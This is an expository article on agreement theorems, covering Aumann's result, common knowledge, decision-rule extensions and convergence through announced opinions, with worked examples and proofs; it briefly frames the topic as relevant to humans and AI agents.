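# Agreement theorems and common-knowledge conditions for humans and AI agents

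## Common knowledge, common priors and Aumann's theorem

Agreement theorems are results in probability and game theory about rational agents who start with the same beliefs but see different evidence. They give conditions under which these agents must still hold the same opinion or choose the same action. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the original theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It shows that two people with the same prior beliefs cannot hold different opinions on a question once those opinions are common knowledge between them. Most of the difficulty lies in the definition of "common knowledge", a technical term that means much more than that both people know something.

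The problem behind Aumann's theorem is whether two agents who want the same outcome but have seen different evidence can keep disagreeing once each has heard the other's opinion. For example, two doctors both want a patient to recover, but one has read the scan and recommends an operation, while the other has the blood results and recommends waiting. The same problem can arise between a person and an AI system.

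Agents have a shared goal when they receive the same payoff from every combination of state of the world and actions. If both doctors look for the plan with the highest expected payoff, a shared goal and identical probabilities give them the same ranking of plans. They can then keep recommending different plans only if their probabilities continue to differ or the best plans are tied. Aumann's theorem concerns reports, meaning stated probabilities, and does not involve payoffs, so it applies to rivals as well as colleagues. A shared goal gives agents a reason to report honestly. Getting from reports to actions requires separate theorems, which the next section covers.

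### States, partitions and what an agent knows

The model starts from a state space Ω, the set of all ways the world might be, exactly one of which is true. An event is a set of states, and it happens when the true state belongs to it. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015), a talk for high-school students, leads up to the theorem with an old puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. A version with two children, Ann and Ben, is enough to illustrate the definitions. Each child sees the other's forehead but not their own. There are four states: both foreheads are muddy, only Ann's is, only Ben's is, or neither is.

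When Ann sees mud on Ben, she cannot tell whether both of them are muddy or only Ben is. When she sees that he is clean, she cannot tell whether only she is muddy or neither of them is. Her information divides the four states into two cells of two states each. This division is called an information partition. An agent knows which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is the true one. We write I₁(ω) for the cell of agent 1's partition that contains the state ω. Agent 1 knows an event E at ω when I₁(ω) lies inside E, meaning that E happens in every state she cannot rule out.

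This model of knowledge assumes agents meet two standards that real people do not. First, an agent never knows anything false, because the true state always lies in her own cell. Second, an agent who does not know E knows that she doesn't, because she has the same information at every state in the cell.

Probabilities come on top of the partitions. An agent's prior p is the probability that she assigns to events before she learns which cell she is in. Her posterior is the result of conditioning on the cell I:

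p(E | I) = p(E ∩ I) / p(I)

An agent's posterior for E is the share of its cell's prior probability that falls within E. Every cell must have positive prior probability for this share to be defined. Agents have a common prior when the same prior p yields everyone's posteriors in this way. Their opinions may still differ widely, but only because they have seen different things.

### From mutual knowledge to common knowledge

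Suppose Ann and Ben both have muddy foreheads. Ann sees the mud on Ben, so she knows that at least one of them is muddy, and Ben knows this for the same reason. This fact is mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows it. But Ann cannot tell whether her own forehead is muddy. If it were clean, Ben would see no mud and could not rule out that both are clean. So Ann does not know that Ben knows that at least one of them is muddy.

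The gap affects what people can infer. Suppose a teacher tells two children with muddy foreheads that at least one forehead is muddy. Both already know this, because each can see the other's forehead. She then asks whether their own foreheads are muddy. Neither can answer the first time, but both can answer the second time, because each realizes that the other would have answered immediately after seeing a clean forehead. Without the announcement, neither could ever answer, however many times she asked. In Aaronson's version, a hundred muddy children all stand up the hundredth time they are asked.

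Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, define common knowledge in levels. M₁(E) is the event that every agent knows the event E, M₂(E) is the event that every agent knows M₁(E), and so on. E is common knowledge at a state if that state belongs to Mₘ(E) for every m.

Common knowledge involves an infinite list of conditions that no one could check one by one, but Aumann gave a finite test. It starts with every state that agent 1 cannot rule out at the true state ω, then adds every state that agent 2 could not rule out if one of those were true. It keeps alternating between the agents in this way until no new states are added. Aaronson describes this as zigzagging between the two partitions. The resulting set, C(ω), is a cell of the meet of the partitions. The meet is their finest common coarsening, which is the most detailed partition whose every cell is both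 a union of agent 1's cells and a union of agent 2's cells. An event E is common knowledge at ω exactly when C(ω) is contained in E.

The finite test and the infinite list are equivalent. Suppose that E happens throughout C(ω). Since C(ω) consists of whole cells, both agents know E at every state in it. The event "both know E" therefore also happens throughout C(ω), so the same reasoning applies to that event, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves the converse by working back along a chain of states. Suppose that E fails at some state in C(ω). A chain leads there from ω, and at each link some agent cannot tell one state from the next. At the second-to-last state, some agent therefore does not know E. At the state before that, some agent cannot rule out this ignorance, and so does not know that the other knows E. Continuing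 back to ω gives a sentence of the form "agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows that … E" that is false at ω.

In the muddy children example, the zigzag from "both" reaches "only Ben" through Ann's partition and "only Ann" through Ben's. From either of these it reaches "neither", so the common-knowledge cell is the whole space. The teacher's announcement eliminates "neither". At least one forehead is muddy in each of the three remaining states, so this fact becomes common knowledge.

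### The theorem and its proof

Let two agents have a common prior p. Suppose that at the true state ω it is common knowledge that agent 1's posterior for an event E is a and that agent 2's is b. Then a = b.

The proof below follows Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey that shares its title with Aumann's note.

1. Let C be the common-knowledge cell C(ω). Because the posteriors are common knowledge, agent 1's posterior is a at every state in C, and agent 2's is b at every state in C.
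2. C is a union of separate cells P₁, …, Pₖ of agent 1's partition. On each of them p(E | Pⱼ) = a, which is the same as p(E ∩ Pⱼ) = a · p(Pⱼ).
3. Add these k equations. The left-hand sides sum to p(E ∩ C) and the right-hand sides to a · p(C). Dividing by p(C) gives p(E | C) = a.
4. C is also a union of cells of agent 2's partition. They may be quite different cells, but the same addition gives p(E | C) = b.
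5. The number p(E | C) cannot have two values, so a = b.

Aumann presented the result with "some diffidence", and Aaronson says it sounds like a mistake until one sees the three-line proof, after which it looks trivial. The proof uses one idea, averaging. If an agent would assign probability 0.7 to rain in whichever cell she found herself, then her probability before she learns which cell it is must also be 0.7. When the two agents' probabilities are common knowledge, each agent's probability is the same in all her cells within a shared set C, so it is also her probability given C.

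Step 1 uses common knowledge, which makes each agent's posterior constant over all of C, not just over the cell that agent is actually in. Step 2 uses the assumption that the agents conditioned on their cells. Step 5 uses the common prior. If the agents had different priors p₁ and p₂, steps 3 and 4 would give a = p₁(E | C) and b = p₂(E | C), which need not be equal. The theorem holds whatever the kind or amount of evidence, and Leifer and Duarte prove it for any finite number of agents by the same argument.

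The addition in step 3 can fail for quantum measurements, and the theorem can then fail too. In *The Quantum Agreement Theorem*, García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa (2026) study two observers, Alice and Bob, who measure separate parts of a quantum system and estimate the probability that the system has some property. They replace common knowledge with common certainty, in which "knows" becomes "assigns probability 1 to". If both measurements commute with the property (roughly, if neither can disturb it), common certainty of the two estimates makes them equal, as in the classical theorem. If Alice's measurement does not commute with the property, the estimates can differ. In their example, Alice assigns the property probability 1/3 after either of her two possible outcomes. Bob's only possible outcome covers both of hers, and he assigns (1 + t)/3, where t, a number between 0 and 1, measures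 the interference between the two branches.

In ordinary probability, if an event has probability 1/3 conditional on each of two disjoint events, it also has probability 1/3 conditional on their union. Quantum interference breaks this rule, so agreement fails. Once a classical record of the outcomes exists, the interference disappears and both observers assign probability 1/3. Leifer and Duarte model agents' knowledge with ordinary partitions and find that agreement also holds for quantum probabilities. They attribute Aumann's result to the structure of the common-knowledge set and the rule for conditioning.

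For classical agents, the theorem extends from the probability of an event to the expectation of any quantity. Bonanno and Nehring caution that the actual estimates must be common knowledge, not just the fact that they differ. The same applies to probabilities. Suppose a quantity equals 1 or 3 with equal chance, one person has learned which, the other has not, and all this is common knowledge. Then it is also common knowledge that the uninformed person's expectation is 2 and the informed person's is not. This is consistent with the theorem, because the informed person's estimate is 1 in one part of the common-knowledge cell C and 3 in the other, so its value is not common knowledge. However, it cannot be common knowledge that one person's estimate is at least some fixed number and the other's is below it. Averaging either person's estimates over C gives the same expectation, which would then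 have to be both at least that number and below it.

### When each knows the other's opinion and they still differ

Common knowledge of two agents' opinions requires more than each agent knowing the other's opinion, though the two conditions are easily confused. An example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, shows why the difference matters. Agent 1's partition has the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and agent 2's has {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event of interest is E = {3, 4}, and the true state is 1.

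| True state | Agent 1's cell | Agent 1's posterior for E | Agent 2's cell | Agent 2's posterior for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | {4, 5, 6} | 1/3 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | {7, 8, 9} | 0 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | 0 |
| 9 | {7, 8, 9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

At state 1, agent 1 considers states 1, 2 and 3 possible. One of these three is in E, so agent 1's posterior for E is 1/3. Agent 2 considers states 1, 2, 3 and 4 possible. Two of these four are in E, so agent 2's posterior is 1/2.

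Each agent also knows the other's posterior. Agent 1 cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart, but in all three agent 2 has the cell {1, 2, 3, 4} and assigns 1/2. Agent 2 considers states 1, 2, 3 and 4 possible. Agent 1 has the cell {1, 2, 3} in the first three and {4, 5, 6} in state 4, and assigns 1/3 in both cases. So the two posteriors differ even though they are mutual knowledge and both agents have reasoned correctly from the same prior.

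Mutual knowledge of the posteriors fails at the second level. Agent 2 cannot rule out state 4. If 4 were the true state, agent 1 could not tell it from 5 and 6, where agent 2's posterior is 0, and so would not know whether agent 2's posterior was 1/2 or 0. Agent 2 therefore knows agent 1's posterior but does not know that agent 1 knows agent 2's. Let F = {1, 2, 3, 4} be the event that the posteriors are 1/3 and 1/2. In the notation above, M₁(F) is {1, 2, 3} and M₂(F) is empty.

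The common-knowledge cell also shows that the posteriors are not common knowledge at state 1. Starting from state 1, agent 2's partition leads to state 4, agent 1's to 5 and 6, agent 2's to 7 and 8, and agent 1's to 9. The cell is therefore the whole space, and neither agent's posterior is constant over it. The averaging step in the proof still holds. Agent 1 assigns E probability 1/3 on six of the nine states and 0 on the other three, while agent 2 assigns it 1/2 on four states and 0 on the other five, so both posteriors average to 2/9, the prior probability of E. But because the posteriors vary across states, their equal averages don't imply that they are equal at state 1.

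García Díaz and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that no finite number of levels of mutual knowledge guarantees that two agents will agree.

The example also brings out a premise that is easy to overlook. The two agents have not exchanged a word. Agent 1 works out agent 2's posterior by knowing how agent 2's information divides up the states, and agent 2 does likewise. Bonanno and Nehring accordingly make the nature of each agent's private information common knowledge from the outset. The editors of the Game Theory Society's *Special issue of Games and Economic Behavior in honor of 50 years* of the theorem put the same condition into their statement of it. An agent in this model may not know what the other has seen, but she knows everything the other might have seen and what each possibility would lead the other to think. For two people who have just met, that is a great deal to ask.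 (If the agents in the nine-state example do start to talk, and announce their posteriors in turn, the disagreement disappears; the section on conversation follows the exchange.)

### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Now suppose two people each look at one fair coin, without seeing the other's. Whichever side they see, each assigns probability 1/2 to the event that the coins match, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Both therefore assign 1/2 at each of the four states. The common-knowledge cell is again the whole space, but this time the posteriors are constant over it, so they are common knowledge whatever the coins show. The two people agree, as Aumann's theorem requires, although they could find out whether the coins match by showing them to each other.

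García Díaz and colleagues use this same two-by-two case to show that the probability on which agents commonly agree can differ from the one they would reach by pooling their information, which means disclosing their partition cells to each other. In the coin example, the agreed probability is 1/2, while pooling gives 1 or 0. The prior and the true state are the same in both calculations, but the probabilities are conditioned on different sets. The agreed probability is p(E | C(ω)), where C(ω) is the large set that comes from the zigzag and leaves out all private detail. The pooled probability is p(E | I₁(ω) ∩ I₂(ω)), which conditions on the small set where the two agents' cells overlap.

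Giving each person more evidence does not necessarily help. Suppose each of the two sees a different hundred fair coins, and the question is whether the total number of heads is even. Each knows whether their own number of heads is even, but still assigns probability exactly 1/2 to an even total, because the other person's number is equally likely to be odd or even. Both probabilities are again 1/2 at every state and therefore common knowledge, even though the two people have together seen all the coins and could answer the question by combining what they know.

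*Agreeing to agree*, by Lehrer and Samet, suggests that such cases are more than a curiosity, because it links common knowledge of agreement about an event to common knowledge of ignorance about it. Lehrer and Samet show that agents with a common prior can have common knowledge that their posteriors for an event coincide if and only if there is a non-empty finite set of states with two properties. At those states, it is common knowledge that the agents cannot tell whether the event occurred, and this remains so when the set itself becomes common knowledge. In the two-coin example, the entire state space is such a set.

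Agents with a shared goal can do worse if they stop when they agree instead of pooling their information. Suppose the two people with the coins win a joint prize if they correctly say whether the coins match. They win half the time if they stop once they find that they agree, but always win if they go on to compare coins. The two doctors are in the same position when they both put the chance of a successful operation at one half. The scan and the blood results, read together, might show whether the operation would succeed, but the doctors can't tell that from their agreement.

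Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who both initially assign a probability of 24/32 (75 per cent) to a false proposition. The scientists run different experiments and exchange estimates until neither can learn anything more from the other's. It is then common knowledge between them that both assign the proposition a probability of 7/9 (about 78 per cent). Neither made a mistake. Conditioning correctly on evidence that is true but partial can move one agent, or both, away from the truth.

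### What kind of evidence the theorem is

Aumann's theorem is that if two agents have equal priors and their posteriors are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal. Disagreement among real people cannot refute the theorem, because it is proved mathematically. When two agents have different posteriors, at least one premise must be false of them, but the theorem does not identify which. Either their priors differ, or someone did not update by conditioning, or their posteriors are not common knowledge, or some other feature of the model does not fit them, such as the partitions or the assumption that all agents know how the others' information works.

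Writers have questioned different premises of the theorem. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, quotes the economist Stephen Morris on the argument that the common prior assumption must be wrong because it rules out public disagreement, which is common among apparently rational people. Aaronson's list of ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion begins with the possibility that people are irrational or dishonest, or at least that their rationality and honesty are not common knowledge. Lederman argues that the list of questionable premises is usually too short, because Aumann's proof uses four assumptions that the usual one-sentence statement leaves out. The agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share, that everyone conditions on it, that whoever knows something knows that she knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood.

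For each of the four assumptions, he describes agents who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities, but who can still disagree when that assumption alone is weakened in a natural way. If he is right, scientists who have argued in print for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, could openly disagree even if they are all rational and share a prior. The sections on the common prior and on common knowledge discuss these doubts.

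The inference from agreement to the theorem's premises is even weaker. Two people with different priors and different evidence can report the same probability by accident or because one copied the other. Their reports can match even if every premise of the theorem fails. Observation and experiment are needed to find out whether actual agents condition correctly or have anything like a common prior.

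## Theorems about actions: when shared goals force the same choice

Aumann's theorem is about stated probabilities, but the two doctors have to choose between operating and waiting. Cave (1983), in *Learning to Agree*, and Bacharach (1985), in *Some Extensions of a Claim of Aumann in an Axiomatic Model of Knowledge*, independently extended the result from probabilities to choices. They showed that agents who follow the same decision rule cannot have common knowledge that they are choosing differently, as long as the rule satisfies the sure-thing principle.

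Bonanno and Nehring retell a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. A police chief puts two detectives, Alice and Bob, on a murder case and forbids them to exchange information. They trained at the same police school, so they would draw the same conclusion from the same clues, but they will probably find different clues. After thirty days each must decide whom to arrest. The night before, they meet in the locker room and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, without mentioning any evidence. If both plans are common knowledge when they leave the room, they will arrest the same person.

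### One rule for both agents

A decision rule D assigns an action to every non-empty set of states. D(I) is the action an agent takes when it knows only that the true state lies in I, so agent 1 takes the action D(I₁(ω)) at state ω. Agents are like-minded if they follow the same rule. Like-mindedness plays the role that the common prior plays in Aumann's theorem, but it doesn't require the agents to reason with probabilities.

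The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with a story that Samet (2022) quotes in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*. A businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat was going to win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican was, so he decides to buy without knowing which. A decision rule D satisfies the principle if, whenever it gives the same action on each of several events that do not overlap, it also gives that action on their union.

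The proof of the theorem parallels Aumann's. Suppose it is common knowledge at ω that agent 1 takes action a and agent 2 takes action b.

1. Let C be the common-knowledge cell C(ω). Agent 1 takes a at every state in C, and agent 2 takes b at every state in C.
2. C is a union of separate cells of agent 1's partition, and D gives a on each of them. By the sure-thing principle, D(C) = a.
3. C is also a union of agent 2's cells, and D gives b on each of those, so D(C) = b.
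4. D assigns only one action to C, so a = b.

Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the action is reporting p(E | I). The averaging step in his proof shows that this rule obeys the principle.

Agents who share a goal and a common prior also share a rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, ties aside. Tarbush (2016), in *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results*, reports Cave's observation that such choices satisfy the sure-thing principle. An action's expected payoff on a union of separate events is a weighted average of its expected payoffs on the parts, so an action that is best on every part is best on the whole. An agent who ignores probabilities and picks the action with the best worst-case payoff also satisfies the principle, as long as no two actions tie.

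### The nine states with a payoff

The example with nine equally likely states shows how this works. The event E is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. Suppose the two agents must each answer the same question, whether to proceed with a project or stop. Proceeding pays 3 if E is true and −2 if it is false, and stopping pays 0. An agent who assigns probability q to E expects proceeding to pay

3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2,

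which is positive when q is above 0.4.

At state 1, the agents' probabilities for E are 1/3 and 1/2. Agent 1 stops, since proceeding has an expected payoff of −1/3, while agent 2 proceeds, with an expected payoff of 1/2. Each knows the other's choice, so a shared goal and mutual knowledge of the choices do not force the same action.

The theorem allows this because the agents' choices are not common knowledge. Agent 1's probability never exceeds 1/3, so agent 1 stops in all nine states. Agent 2 proceeds in states 1 to 4 and stops in states 5 to 9. The common-knowledge cell is the whole space, so agent 2's choice varies within it.

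Suppose the agents announce their choices. Agent 2's "proceed" rules out states 5 to 9. At state 4, agent 1 would then be certain of E and would switch to proceeding, so if agent 1 still says "stop", agent 2 can rule out state 4. That leaves states 1, 2 and 3. Agent 2's probability falls to 1/3, and both agents stop. Stopping is the right choice at state 1, but neither agent can distinguish state 3 from states 1 and 2. The same announcements would therefore lead both agents to stop at state 3, where proceeding would have yielded 3. The next section covers exchanges of this kind.

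The same payoffs show why the sure-thing principle covers only events that do not overlap. Of states 1, 2 and 3, only state 3 is in E. An agent who knew that the true state was 1 or 3 would assign E probability 1/2 and proceed, as would an agent who knew that it was 2 or 3. But an agent who knew only that it was 1, 2 or 3 would assign E probability 1/3 and stop. State 3 belongs to both of the smaller sets, so reasoning from them to their union counts it twice.

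### Moses and Nachum's objection

Moses and Nachum (1990), in *Agreeing to Disagree After All*, objected to the use of D(C) in the proof. In the nine-state example, C is the union of agent 1's three cells, so the proof relies on what agent 1 would do if she knew only that the true state was one of the nine. But she never knows only this, because she always knows which of her three cells she is in. In general, an agent's cells do not overlap, so none of them can be a union of two or more others. Like-mindedness raises a similar problem because it requires the rule to settle what agent 1 would do if she knew only that the state was 1, 2, 3 or 4. Those four states form one of agent 2's cells, but they are not a cell of agent 1's.

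The model has no state in which agent 1 simply knows less than she actually does, as Samet (2010) explains in *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case*. Suppose an agent knows some fact in one state but not in another. In the second state she knows that she does not know it, which she does not know in the first. So whenever her knowledge differs between two states, she knows something in each that she does not know in the other.

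Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree: a syntactic approach*, illustrates the difficulty with a coin in a box. Bob cannot see the coin, but he can see Alice looking at it. Alice has two cells, "heads" and "tails", and their union is supposed to represent an Alice who has not seen the coin. However, in both states Bob knows that Alice knows which side is up. If Alice's information were the union, it would therefore be contradictory, because she would know that Bob knows she knows which side is up, yet she would not know which side is up.

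Moses and Nachum also gave an apparent counterexample, which Bonanno and Nehring describe. One of three suspects, A, B and C, is guilty. Police officers follow a rule with three parts:

- If you know who the culprit is, indict that person.
- If you have cleared exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet.
- If you have cleared nobody, arrest nobody.

This rule satisfies the sure-thing principle trivially, because any two sets of suspects that lead to the same action overlap. Columbo has cleared C and plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans no arrest. When Columbo tells Maigret his plan, Maigret still cannot clear anyone, since Columbo would have the same plan if he had cleared B instead. So the two officers seem to agree to disagree.

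The example does not refute the theorem, because the states must describe what the officers know as well as who is guilty. After Columbo's announcement, four states remain. Either he has cleared C and the culprit is A or B, or he has cleared B and the culprit is A or C. These are two separate cells for Columbo, and he arrests A in both. By the sure-thing principle, the rule must then also prescribe arresting A on their union. That union is exactly Maigret's information, but he arrests nobody, so the officers' rule breaks the principle in this fuller model.

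The rule also wastes evidence. If the four remaining states are equally likely, Columbo's announcement raises the probability that A is guilty from 1/3 to 1/2 without clearing anyone.

The strength of the objection depends on where the rule comes from. For agents who maximise expected payoff, D(C) is the action with the highest expected payoff given C, which can be calculated from the prior and the payoffs even if no agent could ever have exactly the information C. The objection does not affect Aumann's theorem, because p(E | C) is likewise well defined. It is serious for rules that do not come from a prior, such as a police manual, because nothing then determines which action the rule should prescribe for information that nobody could have.

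### Repairs

Moses and Nachum themselves proposed a repair that separates the information relevant to a decision from everything else an agent knows, and applies a stronger sure-thing principle to the relevant part. Tarbush (2016) remarks that it is not always obvious how to find a separation that meets their conditions.

In *Agreeing on Decisions* (2006), Aumann and Hart let decisions depend only on what agents know about basic facts, such as whether it is raining, and not on what they know about each other's knowledge. This avoids the problem with the coin in the box, but Tarbush points out that it also excludes ordinary decisions that depend on what others know. For example, a client may be willing to pay an analyst for advice only if she knows that the analyst is better informed than she is.

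Samet's repair compares two agents in the same state, instead of one agent in two states. His interpersonal sure-thing principle says that if one agent knows that another knows at least as much as she does, and also knows what the other has decided, she must make the same decision. In his version of the detective story, Bob goes home every day at five, while Alice keeps collecting evidence until the early hours. Bob knows that Alice has all of his information and perhaps more, and that she reasons as he does. If he learns her decision, he should adopt it. Maigret is in Bob's position, so he would have to arrest A.

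This principle is too weak to prove the theorem, because it may never apply. In the nine-state example, neither agent ever knows that the other knows at least as much. Samet therefore adds an "epistemic dummy", an agent who never knows anything that the others do not know. In the story he is a third detective, E. P. Dummy, who trained at the same school but gets all his information from television, and everyone knows this. News that he is on the case should not change what Alice or Bob decides. Samet assumes that whenever such an agent joins the model, some choice of decisions for him keeps the interpersonal principle true for everyone.

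The proof uses a dummy who knows exactly what is common knowledge among the others, so his cells are the common-knowledge cells. If it is common knowledge that Alice will take action a and Bob will take action b, the dummy knows both decisions. He also knows that each of them knows at least as much as he does. He must therefore take both a and b, which is possible only if they are the same action. Because the dummy has the information in the set C, the proof doesn't rely on information that nobody could have.

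Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, extends this argument to agents who may hold false beliefs, and finds a result he calls worrying. Suppose one agent is certain in every state that some proposition is true, and another is certain in every state that it is false. If a dummy is present and the interpersonal principle holds, the two must still act alike when they have common belief about their actions. Tarbush considers one reading on which the decision rules cannot depend on the proposition when a dummy is present, so agreement is trivial.

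Two of Tarbush's theorems don't need the dummy. In *A syntactic approach*, he lists the facts that each agent knows in each state and, like Aumann and Hart, lets decisions depend only on facts about the world. To keep a sure-thing principle for non-overlapping information, he also needs a list of facts rich enough that, whenever an agent's information differs between two states, she knows some fact to be true in one and false in the other.

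Tarbush's 2016 theorem adds counterfactual states to the model. He illustrates them with a woman who takes an umbrella when she knows that it is raining heavily and also when she knows that it is very sunny. The original model has no state in which she cannot tell rain from sun, so Tarbush adds such states and leaves everyone else's information unchanged. In them she is, in his phrase, "secretly" more ignorant, because the others still believe that she knows. No agent considers these extra states possible. They make every union of an agent's cells information that she could have had, so that the rule can meaningfully assign it an action. The proof of agreement is essentially the one given above, and Tarbush acknowledges that it would work without the extra states, which supply only the interpretation.

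Samet (2022) shows that the impossibility of agreeing to disagree is itself an extended sure-thing principle. Suppose Adam makes the same decision with each of several bodies of knowledge. The idea behind the sure-thing principle is that only what these bodies have in common can matter to his decision. Suppose Eve also makes a single decision across several bodies of knowledge, and hers have exactly the same things in common as Adam's. The extended principle requires the two decisions to be the same. Samet proves that this requirement is equivalent to the agreement property, whereas his earlier condition with the dummy was sufficient but stronger than necessary. The equivalence clarifies what accepting agreement commits someone to, but it gives no independent reason to accept it, since anyone who doubts that Adam and Eve must agree can also doubt the extended principle.

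### Where a shared goal still permits different actions

Samet also states an assumption that is implicit in the other versions, that Adam can infer what he should do from Eve's decision only if the two have the same interests. Samet's example is two doctors for whom the patient's interest is also their own. But shared interests don't guarantee that two agents will take the same action.

Indifference is one exception. Suppose it is common knowledge that both agents assign E a probability of exactly 0.4. Proceeding and stopping then have the same expected payoff, so one agent can proceed while the other stops, and neither has a reason to change even if both know this. The theorem does not apply because they break ties differently and so do not follow the same rule. A slight change in the payoffs would remove this tie, but others are harder to remove, such as a tie between two identical routes.

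Agents can also take the same action while their probabilities remain different. In the nine-state example, if proceeding instead pays 1 when E is true and −2 when it is false, it is worthwhile only when the probability of E is above 2/3. Both agents then stop in every state, so their choices are common knowledge from the start, and they learn nothing from watching each other's choices. At state 1 their probabilities for E stay at 1/3 and 1/2, and an observer who saw only their choices could not detect the difference.

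More importantly, a shared goal can require different actions, as it does for a surgeon and an anaesthetist. Suppose two teammates each choose one of two tasks, and both receive 1 if both tasks get done and 0 otherwise. They do best by splitting the tasks. They can have identical information, identical probabilities and common knowledge of the whole arrangement, so their different actions need not reflect any disagreement.

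The theorem therefore concerns the answer to one common decision problem. Teammates share a problem when each asks "Who should do which task?", but not when each asks "Which task should I do?" Like-minded teammates cannot have common knowledge that they answer the shared question differently, except that they may favour different plans out of indifference if swapping the tasks would be just as good. For the two doctors, the common problem is whether the patient should have the operation. In shutdown games, described in a later section, a person and a machine have different actions to choose from, so a difference between their actions is not by itself a disagreement.

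### Agreement from watching what others do

Cave and Bacharach's theorem assumes that the agents' choices are common knowledge. Gale and Kariv studied people who start without this knowledge and observe each other's choices over time. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, give a general version of Gale and Kariv's result. Everyone has the same prior and faces the same decision problem, where the payoff depends on the state of the world and their own action. Each person receives private information. In every period, they choose the action with the highest expected payoff for that period, and then see what their neighbours in a network chose. A chain of observation leads from each person to every other.

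If Ann observes Ben, then in the long run any action Ben keeps taking is also optimal given what Ann knows. They therefore settle on the same action, unless Ann is indifferent between her action and his. The result holds for any payoff function of this form and any structure of private information.

Ann can always copy Ben, so her expected payoff in the next period, averaged over everything that might happen, is at least as high as his in this one. Nobody's expected payoff falls over time, since nobody loses information. Because the chains of observation run in both directions, everyone's expected payoff approaches the same limit. If Ann could still do strictly better with her own action than with Ben's in some situations that have positive probability, her long-run expected payoff would be higher than his, which contradicts the shared limit. Mossel and Tamuz note that Rosenberg, Solan and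 Vieille later corrected an error in the original proof and extended the result to strategic agents.

Agreement of this kind may leave most of the evidence unused. Mossel and Tamuz describe a population of more than a hundred people who want to know which of two states is true. Each has a private signal that is correct with probability 2/3, independently of the others. The first hundred form a "Senate", which pools its members' signals and announces the more likely state. Everyone, including the Senate's members, knows only their own signal and the announcement. The announcement is much more reliable than any single signal, so everyone follows it and makes the same choice. The chance that everyone is wrong stays the same however large the population grows, because signals from outside the Senate never affect anyone's choice.

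The outcome depends on how strong individual signals can be. In the Senate example, no signal is strong enough to outweigh the announcement. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz proved that if signals are independent and identically distributed given the true state, and some can be arbitrarily strong evidence for either answer, then the probability that an agreed action is correct approaches 1 as the population grows.

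## Theorems about conversation: how exchanged opinions converge

Aumann's theorem assumes that opinions are already common knowledge and does not explain how they become so. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis explained how this can happen in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982). In their model, two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current probability for an event, and each updates on the other's announcements. They proved that if the state space is finite, the probabilities stop changing after a finite number of turns and are then equal.

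### Announcing probabilities in turn

An announcement is informative because the listener knows how the speaker's evidence divides the states. When agent 1 announces a probability, both agents can discard every state in which agent 1 would have announced a different one. Let S be the set of states that survive all the announcements so far. An agent's current probability for E is p(E | I ∩ S), where I is the agent's original cell.

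In the nine-state example, agent 1's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and agent 2's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. The conversation takes four turns.

| Turn | Speaker | Announcement | States ruled out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
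| 4 | Agent 2 | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

On the third turn, agent 1 announces 1/3 again, and agent 2 learns from this that the state is not 4. Agent 2's announcement had left only states 1 to 4 possible. If the state were 4, agent 1 would have started with the cell {4, 5, 6}, would now know the state, and would announce 1. Agent 2 could not previously tell state 4 from states 1 to 3. Once it rules out state 4, one of the three remaining states is in E, so it moves from 1/2 to 1/3.

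The general proof works the same way. The set S of remaining states is finite, so it can shrink only finitely many times. Once neither agent's announcement would rule out any more states, each agent's number is constant across S. Both numbers are then common knowledge, and they are equal by Aumann's averaging argument applied to S.

The number of cells limits the number of turns. Say agent 1 has k cells and agent 2 has m. Each of agent 1's announcements that rules out any states eliminates what was left of at least one of agent 1's cells. There can be at most k − 1 such announcements, because the cell containing the true state is never eliminated. Similarly, agent 2 can make at most m − 1 announcements that rule out states. After the first turn, an announcement that rules out nothing ends the process, because it gives the other agent nothing to react to. The agents therefore reach their final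 probability within k + m − 1 announcements, which is five in the nine-state example.

### Opinions that stay unchanged before they move

The conversation can last as long as this bound allows while the agents appear to make no progress. If the event is instead {1, 5, 9}, with the same nine states and partitions and state 1 still true, the announcements are 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/3.

Agent 1's first announcement rules out nothing, because each of its cells contains exactly one state from the event. Agent 2's announcement of 1/4 rules out state 9, where agent 2 would have been certain. Without state 9, the cell {7, 8, 9} contains no state from the event, so agent 1 would now announce 0 there, and its repeated 1/3 rules out states 7 and 8. Agent 2 would then have announced 1/2 at states 5 and 6, so its repeated 1/4 rules those out. Agent 1's third announcement of 1/3 rules out state 4,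 and agent 2 finally changes its announcement from 1/4 to 1/3.

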